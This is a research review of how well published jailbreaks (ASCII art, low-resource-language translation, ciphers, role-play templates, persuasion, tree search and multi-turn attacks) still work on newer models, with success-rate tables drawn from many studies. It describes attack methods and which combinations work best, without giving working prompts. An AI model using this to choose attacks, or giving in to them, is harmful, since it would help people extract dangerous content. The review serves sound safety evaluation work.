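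In August 2025 the security firm SPLX reported that a simple character-level disguise worked on GPT-5 at its launch. SPLX sells security testing for AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in finding a weakness. Its demonstration is also much weaker evidence about the disguise's success rate than a count over thousands of attempts would be. Franco recorded 80 successes against Opus 4.8, any of which would have made a similar demonstration. But if SPLX was right, a kind of disguise that researchers had been publishing since 2023 still got past a new flagship model two years later. Franco tested only Anthropic's models, so the 2026 figures can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the weakness since.

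### ASCII art since 2024

Jiang and colleagues' data come closest to a series over time, but they cover only reading. They gave the character test to three 2023 snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 read 10.6% of the characters in March, 13.5% in June and 13.9% in November. GPT-4 read 24.8%, 25.2% and 22.7%. Neither model improved much, so there was no reason to expect changes in reading to make the attack easier or harder that year.

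They also tested three defences that a developer could add without retraining the model. The most effective had another model paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target. This cut the attack's average success rate from 52% to 39%, and on Claude 2 from 52% to 8%. On GPT-4 and Llama 2, however, the attack succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it. A filter for improbable text made almost no difference.

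Later work has mostly introduced new ASCII art attacks and compared them with ArtPrompt. *ArtPerception* (2025) presents an attack that first tests which kinds of ASCII art a model can read. It outperformed ArtPrompt on several open models from 2024, including Gemma 2 and Qwen2. On Llama 3, also from 2024, more accurate reading of the hidden word was associated with more harmful and more complete answers.

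*Safety Paradox* (2026) comes closest to a re-test on recent models. It ran ArtPrompt and the plain-English version of CipherChat as baselines for a new attack, using 520 AdvBench requests on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A baseline is a weak re-test because researchers who want to show that their own attack is better have little reason to repair an old one that scores low. Fang and colleagues found that the gap between rebuilt attacks and their published results can be large even when someone does try to repair them.

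Neither Franco's pool nor Luo and Han's 19 attacks includes ASCII art, and the decline of Base64 is weak evidence of what happened to it. Base64 has one fixed form, which a developer can easily add to the training examples, whereas ASCII art has hundreds of fonts. The ASCII art attack can also succeed when the model cannot read the picture, because the model can guess the word from the rest of the sentence. A newer model might read the word and refuse, or it might only guess better. Running both Jiang and colleagues' character test and their attack on the same snapshot would show which happens.

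## What happened to translation into other languages?

Translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu was one of the simplest jailbreaks of 2023. Translation alone now rarely works on the commercial chat models that researchers have re-tested. GPT-4 answered 13% of a standard set of harmful requests in Bengali in 2023, while GPT-4o answered fewer than 1% of the same requests in a late 2025 test. Some of the answers counted as early successes were also too vague to help an attacker. But translation can still make certain other attacks several times more effective, and few researchers have re-tested the languages that worked best in 2023.

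### Two studies from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. They sent each translation once to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. Human readers sorted the replies into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases. An on-topic answer counted as a success, and the readers did not score how useful it was. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

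| Language | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear | On-topic share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| English (direct request) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as broken if any of the first four languages worked. If the four had been independent chances, the combined rate would have been

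$$1 - (0.469)(0.569)(0.712)(0.840) \approx 84\%$$

so the true figure is close to what four separate tries would give. A request that failed in one language often succeeded in another.

The Hmong results show how much the attack depended on the model's ability to read the language. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests but gave unclear replies to two-thirds of them, often only identifying the language or translating the text into English. As with ciphers, a successor that read Hmong better could be more vulnerable.

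Yong and colleagues also tried Base64, which had worked on 34% of the prompts Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4. It worked on 0.2% of Yong and colleagues' prompts, and they suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards against it. If so, those safeguards did not extend to requests in Zulu. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the translation attack before they published it.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. Google Translate turned the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged a reply unsafe if it contained harmful content or directly answered the request. In a pilot test, GPT-4's judgments agreed closely with human judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

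Deng and colleagues sent each translated request both on its own, as an ordinary speaker of the language might, and with a popular English role-play prompt in front of it. The table gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply, with one attempt per language.

| Language | GPT-3.5, translation only | GPT-3.5, with role-play | GPT-4, translation only | GPT-4, with role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
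| English (no translation) | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Swahili | 7.9% | 83.5% | 6.4% | 43.5% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 83.2% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 71.4% | 11.4% | 52.4% |
| Average of the nine languages | 10.2% | 80.9% | 6.0% | 40.7% |
| Any of the nine languages | 44.8% | 99.4% | 27.3% | 79.1% |

Using translation alone, Deng and colleagues found that at least one of the Swahili, Bengali and Javanese versions worked for 23% of requests to GPT-4. Yong and colleagues got 79% with their four languages on the same snapshot. The choice of languages probably explains most of the gap, because the two studies found similar success rates for Bengali, 12.7% and 13.3%. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource, so "low-resource languages" can mean quite different things from study to study.

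### The Scots Gaelic answers

Yong and colleagues had illustrated their Scots Gaelic result with the opening lines of GPT-4's reply to a request about explosives. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result by sending the same prompt to the June 2023 snapshot, and printed three complete replies. All three began much like the original but continued with generic steps, such as planning, gathering materials and testing the result, and gave no useful information about explosives. An earlier GPT-4 snapshot produced similar replies.

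Souly and colleagues describe the outputs as "generally vacuous or incoherent". A later article by the same team, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), calls the attack "at best only partially successful" and lists translation and Base64 among the "empty jailbreaks".

The published reproduction covers one request, so it doesn't give a corrected rate to replace the 43%. It also doesn't contradict that rate, because Yong and colleagues counted a vague reply as on-topic if it complied with the request. They had noticed that the English role-play prompt drew more detailed answers than translation did, and guessed that GPT-4 writes better in English. The 43% is best read as the share of Scots Gaelic requests that GPT-4 engaged with, which is an upper limit on the share that produced real help for an attacker.

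A weak answer can pass for a jailbreak because quality may drop at several steps. The translator may change the meaning of the request. In one of Yong and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 took a request for a hacking "script" to mean a script for a play. The model may then understand only part of the translated request, and it has to reply in a language it has seen little of, so the reply is more likely to be general than specific. Finally, translating the reply back into English can make a poor answer read smoothly. This helps to explain why Nguyen and colleagues' judges disagreed most about translation.

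Poor language skills can also make a model look safe, as in Xie and colleagues' cipher test. Deng and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave unsafe replies to only 1.7% of requests in the three low-resource languages they tested, but 33% of its replies were irrelevant or unnatural.

### Translation on its own, re-tested

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, provide the best comparison with 2023. They tested six models in ten languages on the same 520 AdvBench requests and on 200 from HarmBench, a more varied collection. GPT-4o judged the replies using Deng and colleagues' instructions.

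On HarmBench, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies ranged from 3% in German to 8% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's ranged from 1.5% in Bengali to 6% in English and Swahili. These differences are small, and GPT-4o's gap between English (4%, or eight requests) and Bengali (8%, or sixteen) could be chance. On Sonnet 4, switching from English to any of the other nine languages would not have helped an attacker.

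The AdvBench results are directly comparable with those of Yong and colleagues. In Bengali, the number of requests that got through fell from 69 of 520 on GPT-4 to four on GPT-4o, and in Arabic it fell from 19 to one. The judge changed from people to GPT-4o, but both counted a reply as a success if it directly answered the request, so a difference in judging is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The drop is good evidence that OpenAI's models had become much better at refusing in these languages.

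The ten languages do not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They used the 47 of Deng and colleagues' requests that Google Translate had translated best, and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

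Marx and Dunaiski compare their low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for Swahili on GPT-3.5, and conclude that newer guardrails have made plain translation less effective. But the 83.49% comes from the version with the role-play prompt. The rate for translation alone is 7.94%, which is no higher than many of the rates a newer model could have had in Marx and Dunaiski's test. Their Swahili result therefore shows no clear decline.

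The Zulu results support their conclusion more strongly. GPT-4o answered fewer than 10% of their 47 Zulu requests, or at most four, while GPT-4 had answered 53% of the Zulu requests in Yong and colleagues' study. Four successes in 47 would be compatible with a true rate of about 20%, but not with 53%. The two studies used different requests, and the sample is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

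Open-weight models did much worse. On AdvBench, Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.7% of requests in English and 51.9% in Bengali. Qwen2.5 14B's rate was 0% in English, 44.8% in Swahili and only 1.5% in Bengali. Native speakers checked samples of the judge's labels in all ten languages except Swahili, which no one on the team spoke. Some of these unsafe replies may be as empty as those Nguyen and colleagues read from other small models. Even so, the pattern suggests that safety training reaches some languages but not others.

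Deng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe replies to 3% to 6% of requests in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, which its tuning covered, and to 19% to 30% in Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. If commercial developers also train language by language, a low rate in Bengali is weak evidence of a low rate in Hmong.

Several studies from October 2026 reach newer models, though none of their results can be compared directly with those of 2023:

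- *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put different parts of a prompt into different languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests in all nine arrangements. The main comparisons use Spanish and Chinese, however, and refusals in such widely used languages were already high in 2023.
- *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages. Its baseline judge found that models refused unsafe prompts less often in most of them than in English translation, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. A refusal judge built for the project found higher refusal rates in the same languages, partly, perhaps, because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. The gap between African languages and English may therefore be smaller than the baseline judge suggests.
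- *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that can call tools and read the pages they retrieve. When requests were in Igbo or Swahili, harm rose in closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer, and in open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. It fell in models with 3 to 14 billion.

The last result is the best reason not to treat plain translation as solved. A translator that softened harmful requests could have produced the same rise, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only translations that three other models had accepted as faithful. The change went in the same direction in every group. The fall in small models fits the idea that they follow instructions in Igbo or Swahili less well. Most of the reassuring results come from chat, where the model only has to refuse a question, and they may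 not carry over to models that take actions.

### Translation added to another attack

Atil and colleagues also combined translation with two published attacks and found that it sometimes strengthened them dramatically. One attack rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic. The other uses a fixed template of rules for the reply, followed by a tuned string of characters. The template comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's paper on simple adaptive attacks, not Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense paper. Atil and colleagues used the version tuned for GPT-4o on every model, so the attack was not adapted to each model in their test. The table shows the share of the 200 HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe reply.

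| Model and attack | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no other attack | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, logic | 61.0% | 61.5% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, template | 15.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no other attack | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
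| Claude Sonnet 4, template | 0.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |

The effect of the template is clearest on AdvBench. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 0.77% of the plain Bengali requests and to 10.96% of the English requests in the template. If the two methods had worked independently, combining them would have produced

$$1 - (1 - 0.0077)(1 - 0.1096) \approx 12\%$$

but the measured rate was 92.5%. On Sonnet 4, plain Swahili got 1.5% and the English template 0.2%, and the two together got 51.4%. A re-test that tried each method separately would have found both models almost safe from either one.

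Sonnet 4's results could reflect a defence that doesn't carry over between languages. Atil and colleagues report that in English the model usually recognised the template as a trick and refused, but in Turkish it sometimes followed the template and answered. Perhaps Anthropic had trained the model on such attacks mostly in English. But Chinese and Turkish helped the attack far more than Bengali did, so how well training covered each language does not by itself explain the pattern.

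The logic attack already worked on 61% of English requests to GPT-4o, and translation added almost nothing. On the two Qwen models, the template worked on about 99% of requests in English but 58% to 71% in Telugu. Translation can add little to an attack that already works, and a model that is weak in the new language may follow the attack's instructions less well.

Deng and colleagues' role-play results show a similar limit. On GPT-4, the role-play prompt's success rate rose from 28% in English to an average of 41% in the nine other languages. On GPT-3.5, translating the role-play instructions as well as the request lowered the average from 81% to 59%. It fell most in the low-resource languages, probably because the model no longer fully understood the instructions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated both of Deng and colleagues' set-ups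 on other models and also found that translation worked much better with the role-play prompt.

Translation seems to make jailbreaks less effective in long conversations. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations that had jailbroken models in English and replayed them, turn by turn, in four African languages. On average, 73% led to harmful replies in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Part of this gap comes from selecting conversations that had already succeeded in English.

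Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates to poor machine translation. They had native speakers correct the opening message and then continue the conversation themselves, which raised the rate by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve. The gains may therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from better wording.

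Fine-tuning works less well as a defence when translation is combined with a role-play prompt. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 examples, mixing refusals and ordinary answers in the ten languages of their test. Unsafe replies to plain translations fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, but with the role-play prompt they fell only from 80.9% to 60.0%. Training on refusals alone gave the safest model but lowered its average accuracy on two ordinary multilingual tests from 47% to 35%.

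Atil and colleagues instead prompted the models to check their own replies for harm. With the template, this cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies in Bengali from 82% to about 25% and eliminated them for Sonnet 4 in Swahili. It had little effect on the smaller open models, which are worse at following such an instruction.

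## Do newer models resist the published attacks as a whole?

Newer versions of the leading commercial models mostly resist the published attacks better, but not with every release or for every developer. A set of 30 published attacks succeeded less than half as often on GPT-5.1 as on GPT-4o. But some open-weight models from 2025 did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a Claude model from 2026 was about three times as vulnerable as its predecessor to the two kinds of attack that a researcher ran on both. Fixed transformations have lost the most effectiveness, while attacks that persuade the model or adapt to its refusals have lost less.

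### Averages over many attacks

A model can learn to refuse one published attack and remain open to the others, so running many attacks on models of different ages under one set of rules is more informative. *JailMeter* tested 11 methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. It applied each method to the same 60 questions and sent the resulting 660 prompts to all twelve models. A small model trained to imitate the paper's full judge scored the replies. It agreed with the human labels on 95% of the 330 hard replies, compared with 97% for the full judge. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within one family.

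Smaller models sometimes looked safer than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated attack and gave incoherent or off-topic replies. This hides some of the newer model's improvement when the older model is smaller, and exaggerates the improvement when the newer model is smaller. The comparison is also limited because the prompts were fixed, so attacks that normally adapt to their target could not do so.

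Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks with the settings from each attack's own paper. The mean success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Most of the drop therefore came after GPT-4o. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released about three months before GPT-5.1, had the lowest average, 9.13%. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, also from 2025, averaged 71.4%, close to GPT-4o.

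The average for GPT-5.1 conceals a huge spread. Six attacks never worked, and the most successful one worked on 94% of requests. The five attacks that try several independent versions of a request, past-tense rewording among them, averaged 50.9%. Three others, which recast the request in a formal format such as code or a database query, averaged 65.2%. No attack belongs to both groups, so together these eight contributed

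$$5 \times 50.9 + 3 \times 65.2 \approx 450$$

of the $30 \times 29.5 = 885$ percentage points behind the average, or just over half. The other 22 attacks averaged about 20%. A customer who read only the 29.5% would overestimate the risk from most published attacks and badly underestimate the risk from a few.

GPT-OSS-120B shows the same pattern at lower success rates. Half of the attacks never worked on it and only five reached 20%, but two reached 82% and 51.1%, both by burying the request inside a longer task. The formal formats that worked so well against GPT-5.1 averaged 2.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle code and structured documents reliably, which gives attackers more formats to exploit, while a research-oriented model is freer to refuse anything that looks suspicious. They did not test this, for instance by measuring how often each model refused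 harmless requests in the same formats.

The success rate would probably fall somewhat on newer models even if nobody had made them safer, because researchers adjust an attack until it works on current models and publish it if it does. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that Fang and colleagues tried to match was for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 74.5% therefore partly reflects how researchers developed these attacks, while most of them were never tuned to break GPT-5.1.

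This advantage can't explain the whole fall. The same attacks succeeded about as often on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-14B, although none of the 28 was matched to a result on either. Attacks developed on GPT-4-class models can clearly work on others, so the drop from about 75% to 30% probably means that GPT-5.1 really does refuse more of them.

### The developer matters more than the date

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench. The table shows the results for six of the models. The "tuned template" is a set of rules for the reply followed by a string of characters that a program has adjusted. The multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages.

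| Model | Year | Cipher | Translation | Tuned template | Multi-turn | Average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 40.0% | 21.0% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 15.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 42.5% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 35.5% | 23.2% |
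| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 50.0% | 28.0% | 95.0% | 64.5% | 61.8% |

In Xu and colleagues' results, a model's developer, and how much safety work that developer does, predicts vulnerability better than the release year. They describe a large gap between earlier and more recent generations, and call the resistance of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "qualitative leap". But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B both came out after o1-mini and were slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among Alibaba's models, the average rose from 35.1% on Qwen2.5-Max to 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, although Qwen2.5-Max is a closed model and may have had filters that an open-weight model lacks.

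They offer three explanations for the improvement in the strongest models: reasoning about safety rules before answering, more testing by outside attackers, and several layers of defence. They did not test these separately. They also considered whether newer models had seen HarmBench's requests in training, as these have been public since early 2024. After two further experiments, they concluded that this exposure could not account for all of the gains.

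Contrary to the general trend, ciphers worked more often on some newer models. They succeeded on 9.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on 40% to 50% of those to DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. This would make sense if the newer models could read the cipher but had not learned to refuse what they read. Translation worked less often on all five later models in the table than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

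The 42.5% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet also looks hard to reconcile with the near-zero success of ciphers against Claude Opus 4.8 about a year later. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness in between, but the two tests also used different attacks. Xu and colleagues used CipherChat, which gives the model sample exchanges as well as a cipher, and those samples accounted for most of the attack's success on GPT-4 in 2023. The ciphers tried on Opus 4.8 only rewrote the request, so they may have been a weaker version of the attack. Nobody seems to have run CipherChat on Opus 4.8.

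### When the newer model does worse

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives the clearest case of a newer model resisting attacks less well than an older one. Franco ran two families of attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 requests for each. In the tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and refines them using the target's replies. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

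| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, share of requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, share of requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined, share of attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, among attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, among attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

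The attacks succeeded half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, lost all of that gain. Given the fourth row, training may explain less of these differences than it first appears, because many of Fable 5's replies were empty and could never count as harmful. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply, the tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The persuasion results barely changed, and persuasion still worked almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

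Counting only the answered attempts has its own bias, because the requests that Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most dangerous. An empty reply also protects the public as well as a refusal does. The figures for all attempts are a better guide to what an attacker could get from each model, while those for answered attempts better show how well a model resists the attacks when it does reply.

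The result depends only partly on the study's rule that four of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 was the most resistant model whether the rule required one vote or all five. Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the most vulnerable when three or more were required. When all five judges had to agree, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is less resistant than Fable 5 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is less resistant than Opus 4.8.

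A more serious problem is that the attacker changed. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. A better attacking model would raise the success rate on Fable 5.1 even if Anthropic had changed nothing. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the gap:

- A stronger attacker should help both kinds of attack about equally, but the gap is far larger for persuasion. This is the weakest reason. Persuasion depends on a single piece of writing, so a better writer could easily matter more there than in a search that gets several tries. Franco also puts the gap under tree search at "exactly zero" among answered attempts, while the table in the same paper has 9.74% and 12.07%.
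- A stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, yet the tree search's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic probably did improve the model there, but this says little about the attacker's effect on other topics.
- The two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family. This is reasonable, although models of the same size can differ a good deal in how well they write.

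Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The attacking model used on Fable 5.1 was newer but about the same size, so it seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Fable 5.1 is probably less resistant than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is unknown. Franco also considers only the direction of the change defensible, and notes that rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

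However, the 8.75% figure for the tree search on Fable 5.1 may be too low. The attacking model itself picked out possible successes for the judges, whereas a separate model did this in the earlier round. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the picks on Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% on Fable 5, which could mean that the attacking model sent them only the obvious cases and missed others.

The three models' failure rates also vary by subject. Opus 4.8 failed on 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts, compared with 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, so most of that improvement lasted. On financial and other crime, the failure rate rose from about 2% on Fable 5 to 13.5% on Fable 5.1. A release can improve on one subject and get worse on another, which a single average for each model doesn't show.

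### The same human-written prompts on two generations

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, also found newer models doing worse, here against attacks written by people. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half with text alone and half with text and an image. Ford and colleagues sent all of them to four models and later to those models' successors. Human raters scored each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The success rate counts replies with any harmful content, including mildly harmful ones.

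| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | Text with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% |

Most of these prompts use role play, persuasive framing, or instructions that forbid the model to refuse. None are transformations, though 66 come closest by adding noise or distractions to the text. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about ciphers or translation, but the prompts do apply the kinds of pressure that Fable 5.1 resisted poorly.

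Replays usually favor the newer model, but that bias should be small here because most of the prompts had failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The rise for Claude is consistent across text-only prompts and prompts with images, and is too large to be chance. For GPT, the whole rise comes from prompts with images, and the small fall on text-only prompts could be chance.

Even that small fall is in doubt, because the paper gives two sets of figures for GPT-4o. The table uses the set from the appendix, which matches the changes that Ford and colleagues discuss. The main results section instead gives 4.3% on text and 6.7% with images, which would make GPT-5 about six times as vulnerable as GPT-4o to text alone. GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o overall on either set, so the direction of the overall change is more reliable than its size.

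A change of raters could also have shifted the scores, as 17 people rated the first round and 12 the second. But if the second group had been stricter, the rates should have risen for all four developers, and they fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. A better explanation is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright far less often. A model that answers part of a request with warnings will sometimes score a 2 where its predecessor's refusal scored a 1. Some of the rise may therefore be a side effect of refusing fewer reasonable requests, but the success rate alone cannot show how much.

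These results don't contradict the sharp fall that Fang and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different models, the judges applied different standards, and the attacks differed. Fang and colleagues took their attacks from papers that OpenAI could read, while Ford and colleagues' testers wrote new prompts. A model could easily get better at resisting published attacks without getting better at resisting new ones.

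### A smaller gap that isn't progress

The MLCommons benchmark results look encouraging for open-weight models. The Resilience Gap, the increase in the rate of unsafe replies under attack, was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, published in October 2026. In version 1.0, attacks raised the rate from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight models.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The results for version 1.0 show how much the choice of models alone can matter. The three smaller models, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the figure for version 0.5. If all eight models count equally, the average for the five larger ones must be

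$$\frac{8 \times 7.57 - 3 \times 21}{5} \approx -0.5$$

points. So the attacks made the smaller models much less safe and, on average, had no effect on the larger ones. Adding or removing a few large models would move the headline figure by more than most real improvements would.

The negative gaps come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, and nobody yet knows whether these models are robust, confused by the attacks or scored wrongly. The choice of attacks could also favour them, because Maple and colleagues kept the configurations that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, which are older models, two of them small. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the three smaller models in the final test, and Maple and colleagues say its gap may be too high as a result. GPT-OSS-120B's result is easier to interpret because its gap of 3.3 points fits the low average that Fang and colleagues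 measured with different attacks and a different judge.

The automatic judge adds a great deal of uncertainty. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would report at least 37.9% unsafe replies even for a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark reported only 18.65%. The 859 replies with human labels must have been much harder to judge than typical ones, which makes their error rates unsuitable for correcting the results. If the judge makes more false alarms on replies to attacks than on replies to direct requests, some of the 7.57 points may not be real.

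### What has faded and what remains

The studies agree more about which kinds of attack still work than about how much safer each new model is. In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding and Unicode tricks, orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text drew unsafe replies 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, less than four points above the 11.08% rate for direct requests. Maple and colleagues caution that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests, in which case a more capable successor could be more vulnerable.

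That explanation is much less likely for the Claude models, which can read simple encodings and almost never gave harmful replies to fixed transformations. Those transformations made up 70% of Franco's attempts on Opus 4.8 but only 6% of the confirmed successes. The other 94% came from persuasion and from attacks that rewrite the prompt after a refusal. Rewriting usually succeeded within the first step or two, if it succeeded at all, so an attacker gained little by continuing. No human expert was involved.

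Whether persuasion also works best on much weaker models depends on the judge. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on three small open-weight models, persuasion had the highest success rate of eight attacks, 52.7%, when a language model judged the replies using the StrongREJECT instructions. Its rate was only 6.7% when the trained classifier judged them. The persuasion attack also had five versions of each request, so part of its lead under the first judge may come from extra tries.

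A multi-turn attack was similarly durable in the tests by Xu and colleagues. It succeeded on 53% of requests to o1-mini, compared with 2% for translation and 0.5% for the cipher. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges and so prepares a model poorly for a long conversation. Most of the other comparisons, including the MLCommons benchmark and the one by Ford and colleagues, test only single messages and would miss this weakness.

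However, adapting to refusals does not always help. Across the ten models Fang and colleagues tested, attacks that revise the prompt after seeing the target's replies had the highest average success rate of any group, at 60.3%. On GPT-5.1, these attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for attacks that try several independent versions. The tree search that was the strongest attack on all three of Franco's Claude models scored 0% on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when a model's refusals contain information the attacker can use. They kept each attack's published settings, while Franco used a newer attacking model, so the 0% may underestimate what a modern version could do.

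The adaptive attacks have weakened too, though by less. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a tree-search attack succeeded on 65% of requests to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the three Claude models, it succeeded on 5% to 9%. The developers, requests and judges all differ, so only the rough scale is comparable. In a similarly rough comparison, Base64's success rate fell from about a third of requests on GPT-4 to at most 1% on Opus 4.8. An attacker who tries one fixed disguise on a leading Claude model will now almost always fail, but one who uses another model to rewrite the request can still expect to succeed on roughly one request in 12 to 20.

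## What do re-tests reveal about how developers fix published attacks?

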